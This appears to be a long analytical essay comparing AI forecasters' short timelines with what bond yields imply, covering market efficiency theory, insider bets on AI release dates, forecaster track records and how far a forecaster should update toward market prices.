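Milgrom and Stokey acknowledged that their result raises the puzzle of how information gets into prices if the people who have it don't trade. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that their model avoids the problem by assuming that every trader can calculate the correct price. Real traders have to find it by buying and selling, which gives the better informed a chance to profit.

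They also need that profit to cover their costs. In 1980, the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already contained all information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would gather it and prices could not contain it. Prices must stay wrong by enough that the profit from research covers its cost. A fund that manages $200 million and spends $2 million a year on research has to beat the market by one percentage point a year to break even.

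This explanation fits small errors better than large ones. Most of the arguments for short timelines are free to read, and even a $10 million study of them would be cheap compared with the $1 trillion Chow and colleagues thought was at stake. The explanation could account for a gap of decades only if no affordable amount of research can settle when AI will transform the economy. That may be true, but then forecasters should be less confident too.

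Traders can also disagree because they started with different beliefs. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* mentions the view that speculation makes no sense without such differences. In 1978, Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that different beliefs can push a price above what anyone thinks the asset will pay. Suppose investors A and B both expect a share to pay $50, and both think good and bad news are equally likely. A reacts strongly to news and would expect $80 after good news and $20 after bad. B reacts less and would expect $60 or $40. The owner can sell the share to A for $80 after good news or to B for $40 after bad, so it is worth $60 today.

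This requires that people who think the share is overpriced can't easily sell it short. Edward Miller made a simpler argument about such markets in 1977. If 100 investors value a share at amounts spread evenly from $1 to $100, and there are only 20 shares, one per buyer, the 20 most optimistic investors will own them and the price will be about $80. The pessimists can't push the price down because they own no shares to sell.

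Miller's argument could help explain why AI shares are expensive while bond yields are moderate. The people most optimistic about AI profits would own the shares, and the people who least expect a boom would own long-term bonds, so the two prices would reflect the beliefs of different people. The effect is probably weaker for Treasuries, because there are so many of them that people with fairly average beliefs must own some, and any owner who changes their mind can sell.

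Aumann cited John Harsanyi's view that people given exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson later argued more specifically about where priors come from, such as genes, upbringing or training. People who learn that someone else has a different prior can reasonably keep their own only if they believe the process behind it was more likely to produce an accurate prior. If Ann learns that a coin toss made her optimistic and Ben pessimistic, for example, she has no reason to think her optimism is more accurate.

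For AI, this means that a forecaster whose friends in San Francisco taught them to take exponential trends seriously needs a reason to think those friends are better guides than a bond trader's teachers, who stressed how rarely growth rates change. The forecaster can point to how well trends in computing have held up, and the trader can point to more than a century of stable growth in rich countries. Under Hanson's argument, either could be right, but the forecaster can't treat a short timeline as a matter of temperament that needs no defence.

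### Five causes and their signs

The gap between short timelines and bond prices could have at least five causes, and each should leave a different trace.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The two sides are predicting different milestones | The gap mostly disappears when both give a date for the same event |
| They agree about capability but not about its effect on growth | They go on disagreeing about output after the capability arrives, and its arrival barely moves yields |
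| Investors value money unusually in an AI boom (the price of risk) | People who hold bonds at today's yields give short timelines when asked directly |
| One side has private information | Prices move shortly before announcements, and the gap narrows once the information is public |
| One side is making an error | Its forecasts keep moving in the same direction, in response to facts that were already public |

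Repeated revisions in the same direction are a sign of error because nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecast will change, even if it changes a lot. If forecasters could tell that next year's news would bring their date forward, they should bring it forward now. A few revisions in the same direction can happen by luck, so only a long run of them is strong evidence of error.

The disagreement probably has more than one cause. The easiest to confirm is the difference in milestones, because their definitions are public. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 concerns neither explosive growth nor extinction.

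### From automated researchers to 30% growth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher will exist by the end of 2036 and, if it does, a 50% chance that a boom with growth of 30% a year will also have begun by then. Ignoring other routes to a boom, the forecaster's overall chance of one is 45%. The simple bond model implies about 20%, assuming that AI caused the whole rise in the ten-year real yield since 2022 and always brings a boom rather than extinction. Investors could have reached that 20% in very different ways.

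| | Superhuman AI Researcher by 2036 | Boom by 2036 if so | Boom by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Investor who doubts the capability | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Investor who doubts the growth | 90% | 22% | 20% |

Today's yield doesn't show which of these two investors is setting it, but its response to the arrival of the automated researcher could. The investor who doubted the capability would raise their estimate of the chance of a boom from 20% to 50%, and in the simple model with *σ* at 1, the ten-year yield would rise by roughly 2.7 percentage points. The investor who doubted the growth would raise their estimate only from 20% to 22%, which would add less than 0.2 points to the yield.

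Yields fell around model releases, which is weak evidence that investors' main doubt is not about AI capability. If it were, good news about capability should have pushed yields up. However, releases so far have been small steps compared with full automation of AI research, and the two main studies have conflicting findings on whether the amount of progress affected how yields responded.

An investor can have good reasons to doubt that AI will make the economy grow 30% a year. Suppose AI does half of all the work in the economy at no cost, people do the other half, and neither half can substitute for the other. Workers move to the tasks that still need them, so output doubles. If this takes ten years, it adds about seven percentage points a year to growth. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold. To achieve that, AI would have to take over about 93% of the work.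 A company could automate all of its research long before anyone automated 93% of construction, nursing and farming.

People who expect a boom reply that automated researchers would quickly design the robots to do this remaining work. The main disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to build and install machines, run physical experiments and get permission to use the results. Someone who works in AI research may know little more about this than a bond investor.

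The price of risk narrows the gap further. The same ten-year yield implies a 20% chance of a boom if *σ* is 1, but about 29% if *σ* is 0.5, as the growth surveys suggest. If the people who buy bonds expect to miss out on the boom, the implied chance could be higher still, or the yield might not be evidence about it either way. An ordinary disagreement about how quickly technology spreads could explain the rest of the gap for the forecaster at 45%. A 90% chance of 30% growth by 2030 is much harder to reconcile with today's yields unless someone has made a large error.

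### What laboratory staff know

People who work at AI companies see models before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so some of its staff knew what the model could do about seven months before the public. People at AI companies may also know which research ideas failed, how much computing power their company has ordered and how much AI is speeding up their work.

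Such knowledge could justify a forecast that differs from the public's by a year or two. Someone who always sees models seven months early knows roughly what everyone else will know seven months later. Seven months of news can matter, since Kokotajlo moved his even-odds date from about 2029 into 2027 in less than three months. But only a very unusual secret could explain a gap of several decades.

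The history of the gap is also evidence against private information as its main cause. When Chow and colleagues published their post in January 2023, yields implied a much later date than many forecasters expected, and they still do. Almost everything important that staff then knew about their models has since become public. If secrets had caused the disagreement, it should have shrunk more than it has. Staff may have new secrets now, but those will become public too.

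Many prominent forecasters don't work at AI companies. The METR report that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts drew on Anthropic's internal progress, but once it was published, bond traders had the same access to it as Kokotajlo.

If staff at AI companies knew that a transformation was close, we would expect them to act on it, but most of their likely actions would be ambiguous. Working at an AI company or keeping its shares makes sense for anyone who expects the company to do well, with or without explosive growth. Quitting to spend time with family, taking out a large loan or ceasing to save for retirement would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely hear about such choices.

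Company spending is easier to observe. The executives who decide on data centres at Alphabet know what Google DeepMind is working on, and their counterparts at Microsoft work closely with OpenAI. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the companies' spending makes sense even if AI adds less than a percentage point a year to growth. Executives who knew that 30% growth was a few years away would presumably want to spend more. But shortages of chips and electricity may limit how much they can spend, so current spending is only modest evidence that they lack such knowledge.

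### Bets on release dates

Some staff seem to have traded on what they know, in contracts about when companies will release their products. Wired reported that OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential company information on prediction markets (Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*). OpenAI hasn't revealed who the employee was or what they traded (Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*).

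Polymarket's trades are public, although the traders use pseudonyms. The data company Unusual Whales examined the trades and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI, going back to March 2023. The positions included bets on the release dates of the video generator Sora and of GPT-5. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 accounts with no previous activity bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

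Suspected insider profits from bets on AI releases are small by Wall Street's standards. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Four accounts that had bet in the preceding week on a release by 13 December made just over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes an account, AlphaRaccoon, that reportedly made more than $150,000 on the timing of Google's Gemini 3.0. Nobody has proved that its owner had inside knowledge of that release.

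US prosecutors have since charged a Google software engineer over other bets from the same account. They allege the engineer used internal data to bet on Google's rankings of popular searches, risking about $2.75 million and making $1.2 million (Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). This was the first such case against an employee of a public company, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). Google said all its employees had access to the tool the engineer used (OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026)). In September, the engineer asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026)).

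*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) estimates how common such trading is by screening more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for trades that were unusually large, profitable, well timed and one-sided. The screen flagged 210,718 trader-market pairs, with an estimated abnormal profit of about $143 million over two years. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time. That rate is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who buys at 70 cents should win about 70% of the time and the screen selects for profitable trades. Mitts and Ofir found the result far outside the range expected from chance, but they acknowledge that some of the patterns could be coincidences or parts of larger strategies.

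Insider trading can make a price more accurate. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that the exchange "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insiders hurt other traders but help people who only want to know the probability.

The benefit is smaller if other traders respond by leaving. Suppose a contract has a fair price of 50 cents, one order in ten comes from someone who knows the answer, and the rest are equally likely to be buys or sells. To avoid losing money, a dealer who doesn't know the answer has to sell Yes for at least 55 cents and buy it for at most 45. People who think the chance is 53% then have no reason to trade, so their opinions don't affect the price. Companies have also begun to discourage insiders. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and found few with explicit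 rules on prediction markets, but OpenAI had added a ban before it fired the employee.

These cases show that information from AI companies can reach a price within hours, but that information is usually narrow. The suspected insiders bet on dates a few days or weeks away, which the company had often already chosen. No known case involves an employee betting on what AI will do to the economy in the 2030s, which no company can decide in advance as it does a launch date.

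The available contracts may explain part of this pattern. Struct's *Will Gemini 3.0 be released by November 30?* lists 3,568 traders and $6 million of volume for the Gemini 3.0 contract, far more than Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027 had. An insider who wanted to make a large profit from a short timeline would need to trade shares or bonds. OpenAI bans its staff from using confidential information for any personal gain, which presumably covers those trades. The absence of known long-term bets is therefore only weak evidence that staff have no useful long-term information.

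### How forecasters could be wrong together

People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to study it, write about it and join groups that forecast it. Suppose 5% of computer scientists have short timelines for reasons unrelated to the evidence, and they are ten times as likely as their colleagues to become AI forecasters. They would make up about a third of the forecasters, and a reader could mistake their view for an expert finding.

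Selection doesn't prove that people with short timelines are wrong. Some people enter a field because they find the evidence convincing, just as most climate scientists believe in climate change. A better test is to pay people with no prior interest in AI to study the arguments and see whether they end up with short timelines too.

Forecasters in the same circle also share data and assumptions. If a single mistake would affect all of them, six who agree provide much less evidence than six independent forecasters. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8, the average of all six forecasts is only as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent ones. With a hundred forecasters, the equivalent number rises only to about 1.25. The AI Futures Project's forecasters use different models, but all of them relied to some extent on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

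Shared assumptions probably matter most in the step from capability to growth. Forecasters get frequent feedback on what AI can do, because companies release new models every few weeks, but nobody has had any feedback on whether automated research leads to 30% growth. A group could therefore have an excellent record of predicting capabilities and still share a mistaken assumption about growth.

### Whether bond traders think about AI timelines

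Investors have different weaknesses. Clients judge bond managers by recent returns, so few managers have much reason to study what might happen in 2035. Managers also usually risk their careers more by predicting a transformation that never comes than by missing one that everyone else missed too. And traders' training does little to help them assess the prospect of 30% annual growth, which no large economy has sustained.

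Soon after Chow and colleagues published their post, a commenter argued that the traders who set bond prices had not assigned any probability to transformative AI. Share prices are good at predicting which companies will succeed because traders study those companies in detail, and those who do it well get more money to invest. By contrast, the commenter expected trading firms' internal messages to contain no discussion of how AI timelines affect interest rates, and thought the few traders who had considered it would control too little money to matter. On this view, low yields in 2022 did not mean that the market had rejected short timelines.

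Another reader replied that this rejects the efficient market hypothesis, while the post was addressed to people who accept it. A third suggested that traders might ignore AI timelines because they can't make money from them, which would be consistent with efficiency. The second reader answered that, if so, we would expect to find firms that had studied the trade carefully and decided against it, not firms that had never thought about it.

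The objection does imply a market inefficiency, as the replies say, but it could still be true. Other commenters cited the start of the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China locked down Wuhan, although epidemiologists had warned about pandemics for decades. Investors can evidently neglect a publicly known danger outside their experience. But they corrected that mistake within weeks, once the disease spread in Europe, whereas the supposed mistake about AI has lasted for years.

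One commenter's experience suggests that few people were paying attention to distant interest rates. The commenter spent nearly two months trying to sell a December 2032 futures contract on short-term interest rates, gradually lowering the price, but found no buyer and traded the September 2029 contract instead. This is a single anecdote about an obscure contract, and the market for thirty-year Treasuries is far more active. Still, someone who buys a thirty-year bond to match a pension owed in 2056 doesn't need an opinion about growth in 2040.

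The objection was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. PIMCO has studied how AI affects long-term interest rates, US officials argue in public about whether AI justifies lower rates, and the Citrini essay worried shareholders. Professional investors clearly think about AI. But most of this discussion concerns productivity, jobs and data centres, and someone can study all three without asking whether the economy might grow by 30% a year.

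Researchers could learn more about the source of the disagreement by surveying the managers of large bond funds than by watching yields for another year. The survey could ask for the probability that growth will exceed 30% in any year before 2036, and for the reasons behind each estimate. If many managers left the question blank, that would support the commenter. Low estimates with detailed reasons would point to a real disagreement about growth. High estimates from managers who still hold thirty-year bonds would mean that the yield was never a forecast of the date.

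## How forecasters and markets have done so far

Past predictions can also help show which side is more likely to be wrong, but only if they resemble the prediction in dispute. Bond yields depend on economic growth, so success at forecasting AI's test scores is only partly relevant. A market's success at uncovering a fact that somebody already knows is also only partly relevant, because nobody knows when AI will transform the economy.

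### Forecasts of AI capabilities

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the largest forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four results in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
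| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That would be overwhelming evidence if the four results were independent, but the rapid improvement of language models probably explains all of them. If they count as a single observation, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

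The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but they were wrong. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

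Later forecasts of AI capabilities have also mostly been too slow. The median expert on the Institute's standing panel expected AI to reach 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of those problems.

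Predictions that AI would advance faster than it did have a longer history. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), and found that more than a third of them expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were made.

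AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more recent failures, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Of the site's five settled predictions, the only one that came true was that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. Yudkowsky won a bet with Christiano on that prediction, though he had committed only to a probability above 16%.

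Five famous claims are too few to estimate a failure rate, and grading them as hits or misses ignores how late they were. Todd found that developments that AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. A prediction that comes true a year late is graded a miss, although it was far closer than a forecast of 2054.

A hit rate also means little without knowing how likely the predicted events seemed beforehand. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as fully correct, which could be excellent or poor depending on those probabilities. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions from 2024 as on track, one (the decline of open models) as wrong, and four as undecided.

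### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted. Progress was slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems. The group had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey, analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, also predicted too high a score on this test. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%.

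By August, the AI Futures Project had raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the second grading left out the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025. The grade also depends on the type of average used. In February, the group averaged its results by category, but the mean over individual predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%.

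One category, how much AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%. Lifland said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping at the time it published the scenario.

A pace below 100% is also roughly what the group expected, because the scenario followed the group's most likely year for AGI and its members' median dates were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

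### Forecasts of economic effects

Hinton's prediction shows why forecasts of AI's capabilities should be judged separately from forecasts of its economic effects. AI can become very good at reading scans without reducing the demand for radiologists. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even in *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has revenue of only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was around $65 billion a year. But $100 billion is about 0.3% of US output, so a forecaster could be right about revenue and still be wrong about economic growth.

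Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they have been right. This doesn't favour either side, because someone who expects explosive growth in 2032 and someone who never expects it would both have predicted ordinary growth in 2026. The tournament's next questions, which resolve in 2030, will be a better though still indirect test. They cover measures such as labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of US output.

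In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't identify the people whose long-term forecasts deserve trust.

### The drift test

The drift test checks whether the direction of someone's revisions was predictable. For a good forecaster, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow:

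*p(today)* = E[*p(tomorrow)*]

Revisions can average zero even if fewer than half of them go up. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance might correctly expect a 90% chance that their estimate will fall to 5% and a 10% chance that it will jump to 55%, which still averages 10%.

The rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, not to a median date. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the median date is always about 14 years away, so it moves one year later for every year in which the event doesn't happen. This drift is predictable, but it isn't an error. So a median that keeps moving earlier is more suspicious than one that slowly moves later.

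The Metaculus forecast for general AI kept moving earlier, from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024, according to a 2025 review of expert forecasts that Todd wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. During 2025 it moved slightly later, to around 2033. A drop that large suggests the forecasters of 2020 were badly mistaken, updated too slowly, or both. But the site's users also changed over those years, and a run of surprising models could have moved even a good forecaster's estimate a long way.

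The AI Futures Project has published its members' past forecasts, which makes it easier to apply the test to individuals. The table shows their median dates for AGI, taken from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years from the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the early forecasts were for slightly different milestones.

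| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, both moved much earlier again after METR's report.

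Lifland's first five revisions, three of them during 2024, all moved the date earlier. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. Lifland attributes one revision in 2024 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, and one in 2025 partly to corrections to the group's own model, neither of which is a new fact about AI.

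The direction of past revisions was a poor guide to the direction of the next one. Extrapolating from Kokotajlo's history in January 2025 would have suggested an even earlier date, but over the next year his median moved later by about three and a half years. Extrapolating from that change in January 2026 would also have predicted the wrong direction.

Whether the November move fails the test depends on how much of the news was new. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the latest updates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If that is right, the direction of the move was predictable. But METR's estimate came from outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal data, so forecasters could reasonably give it more weight than a company's own claims.

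The size of revisions offers another check. If a probability starts at *p*, the squares of its changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin use this fact to detect overreaction. At the start of 2025, Kokotajlo gave AGI roughly even odds of arriving by 2027, so the total should average about 0.25. If this probability fell to 20% by January 2026 and returned to 50% in November, those two moves alone would add up to 0.18, and the final answer would add another 0.25, for a total of 0.43.

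That would be more movement than average, but a good forecaster could easily move that much by chance. Ryan Greenblatt's revision is unremarkable by the same measure. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised an estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. This adds about 0.02 to a total movement that should average 0.13.

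Changes in one forecaster's predicted dates can raise doubts about how that person forecasts, but they can't show whether the latest date is too early or too late. Looking at several forecasters together doesn't help much, because they were all responding to the same models and reports.

### When prices found the answer quickly

The two successes that Chow and colleagues cite are impressive, but the original studies are more modest than the short versions suggest. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin examined the Challenger disaster of 28 January 1986 in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003). Shares in all four of the shuttle's main contractors fell within minutes. By the end of the day, Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, was down about 12%, while the other three were down around 3%. That June, a presidential commission blamed a seal in one of the boosters.

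Maloney and Mulherin could not find out how traders picked out Thiokol so quickly. The traders may have been lucky, since a random choice among four companies would be right a quarter of the time.

The RAND Corporation destroyed its employee Armen Alchian's study of the hydrogen bomb as a threat to national security. Joseph Newhard repeated the study in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014). The 461% rise was in the shares of one company, Lithium Corporation of America, over all of 1954. The shares rose 28% in March, the month of the first test in the series. Most of the year's gain therefore came in other months, when other news could have contributed. The March rise is still good evidence that secret information affected the price.

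### When prices moved late

Investors responded to COVID-19 before the crash of early 2020, but too narrowly. In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (2020), Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found that companies with more exposure to China began to underperform in January. Investors started to favour companies with plenty of cash and little debt only when the virus spread in Europe and the United States. The S&P 500 fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March.

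Investors evidently treated the virus as a problem for Chinese suppliers when it was a threat to the whole economy. Someone with a short AI timeline could argue that investors are now making a similar mistake, pricing demand for chips correctly but overlooking what the chips will do.

Forecasting platforms have a mixed record on the pandemic. In a review in Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus recalls learning of the danger from the site in February 2020 and cancelling a trip. But in December 2021, the price of a Kalshi contract implied a 3% chance that German cases would reach a level they did reach a week later because of the Omicron variant. Similar Kalshi contracts averaged only $8,000 in trading.

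Niall Ferguson concluded in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market between the 1848 Revolution and the Outbreak of the First World War* (2006) that the war surprised bond investors, even though people had discussed the possibility for years. Yields on the great powers' bonds barely reacted to the growing tension before 1914. They moved sharply only in the last week of July 1914, about a month after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

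Prices may have stayed calm even if investors saw the danger. Suppose a war would cut the value of a perpetual British government bond by 40%, and investors gave it a 10% chance. The bond's price would be about 4% lower than if war were impossible, and its yield would rise from 3.4% to about 3.54%. Nobody could detect such a small difference without a baseline. Investors had also seen crises over Morocco and the Balkans pass without a general war, so ignoring the warnings had paid off several times.

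Of these four cases, the war is the closest to transformative AI. People had debated it publicly, it affected whole economies, and investors had no recent experience of anything like it. But the war began within days, while AI has been improving visibly for years, which gives investors more opportunities to correct a mistake. Historians study 1914 because the war happened, and few people study the predicted upheavals that investors ignored and that never came, so we can't tell from a handful of famous failures how often markets miss such changes.

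### AI systems that beat markets

If a small company can build software that reliably beats market prices, those prices are less likely to contain all available information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports two such claims from startup founders in July 2026. One was that a founder's system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other was that a company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, whose returns don't depend on whether shares rise or fall overall.

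Both claims rest on what the founders told the blog's author, Scott Alexander, who believed them. The gain on Kalshi is hard to attribute to luck, because the money had to multiply almost fivefold every month. The claim about shares is weaker. If a portfolio's returns typically vary by 20 percentage points from year to year, a manager with no skill has about an 11% chance of beating the market by 25 points in any one year. With several companies trying, one would quite likely succeed by chance and tell people about it.

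There is better evidence that AI systems forecast about as well as skilled people. Metaculus runs a regular contest between its professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie (*p* = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute also found parity, though de Neufville works with Preseen, which makes such systems.

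These contests use questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. Some papers that claim AI beats superforecasters instead tested it on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on those results because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

A bot that matches the best human forecasters can still make money on Kalshi, since skilled people do too. A bot's main advantage is that it can search hundreds of small contracts for mistakes that aren't worth a person's time. The founder with the $2 million didn't expect to repeat that result, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

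The claims therefore show that forecasters can beat the prices of small contracts, but they don't show the same for Treasuries. Asterisk's review, whose author now runs the company behind the claim about shares, found that among contracts lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Even the most heavily traded of these contracts are tiny compared with the bond market. The bots' record also comes from questions that settle within months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it unknown how far the bots' success extends to less conventional questions.

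### How long a record would have to be

AI has not transformed the economy in the almost four years since the low yields at the end of 2022, which counts slightly in the market's favour. Someone whose median was then ten years away, with a constant hazard rate, would have given a 76% chance of four years without a transformation. With a five-year median, the chance would have been 57%. Someone who thought a transformation impossible would have given 100%, so the evidence favours that view by 1.3 to 1 over the first forecaster's and by 1.7 to 1 over the second's.

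Four more ordinary years would raise those ratios to about 1.7 and 3. An observer who began equally confident in the five-year median and in impossibility would still give the five-year forecaster a 25% chance of having been right about the hazard rate.

Forecasters have many more results to judge than markets do, but almost all of them concern capabilities. They show that superforecasters and most AI researchers underestimated how fast capabilities would improve between 2022 and 2026. Neither record is long enough to show when economic growth will change, because no forecast of explosive growth has come true yet.

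## How far a forecaster should move toward the market

Past records don't settle whom to trust about growth, but a forecaster can still treat a bond price as evidence. That requires estimating how likely the price would be if transformative AI were coming soon and if it weren't.

### Updating on low interest rates

Suppose a forecaster who hasn't looked at any prices gives a 60% chance to transformative AI within ten years. They then learn that long-term real rates are low. Low here means below 5%, a level rates never passed in the data Chow and colleagues collected. The thirty-year yield of 2.97% is low by this standard, even after its rise in 2026.

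If AI isn't coming that soon, rates would probably be low anyway, say 95% of the time. If it is coming, rates would be low only when markets had failed to notice. Let *n* be the chance that markets would notice. Bayes' rule then gives the revised forecast:

0.60 × (1 − *n*) / (0.60 × (1 − *n*) + 0.40 × 0.95)

If prices would reflect a short AI timeline 30% of the time, the forecast falls from 60% to about 53%. If they would reflect it 80% of the time, the forecast falls to 24%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting forecasts.

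| Chance that markets would notice | Starting from 20% | Starting from 60% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 30% | 16% | 53% | 87% |
| 50% | 12% | 44% | 83% |
| 80% | 5% | 24% | 65% |
| 95% | 1% | 7% | 32% |

Two forecasters can agree about everything in AI research and still end up almost 30 percentage points apart because they disagree about how likely bond traders are to push rates up if AI is coming. If that chance is 5%, neither forecaster should move toward the market, because rates would then be low equally often whether or not AI was coming.

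### What noticing requires

For AI to push yields up before a boom, traders have to consider that a boom might come, conclude from today's evidence that it is likely, and respond in a way that raises yields. They might not respond that way if, for example, bondholders expect to miss the boom. Suppose the chances of these steps are 75%, 50% and 70%, each assuming the previous ones have happened. The chance of all three is then about 26%. If yields would be high for unrelated reasons in 5% of the remaining cases, the total chance of high yields is about 30%.

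To reach a total of 80%, each of the three chances would have to be about 92%, which is especially hard to defend for the middle step. Even a perfectly efficient price reflects only what people can know now, and today's evidence may not reveal a breakthrough that happens in 2034.

However, splitting a claim into steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely, and a forecaster who wants to keep a short timeline has a motive to give each step a low probability. Prices can also adjust without every trader noticing, as long as those who do notice have enough money. Chow and colleagues think the useful question about efficiency is how quickly information reaches prices, and that for most things the answer is "pretty fast", so they would presumably choose a much higher figure than 30%.

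Moving between 30% and 50% of the way toward the market seems reasonable for someone who expects a boom. Someone who expects extinction should move further, because most of the models in which AI lowers yields don't apply to that scenario. If the third chance rises from 70% to 100%, the forecast in the example falls to 48% instead of 53%.

### Averaging two probabilities

When a forecaster can read a price as a probability of the event they are forecasting, they can instead average it with their own probability. A common method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5.

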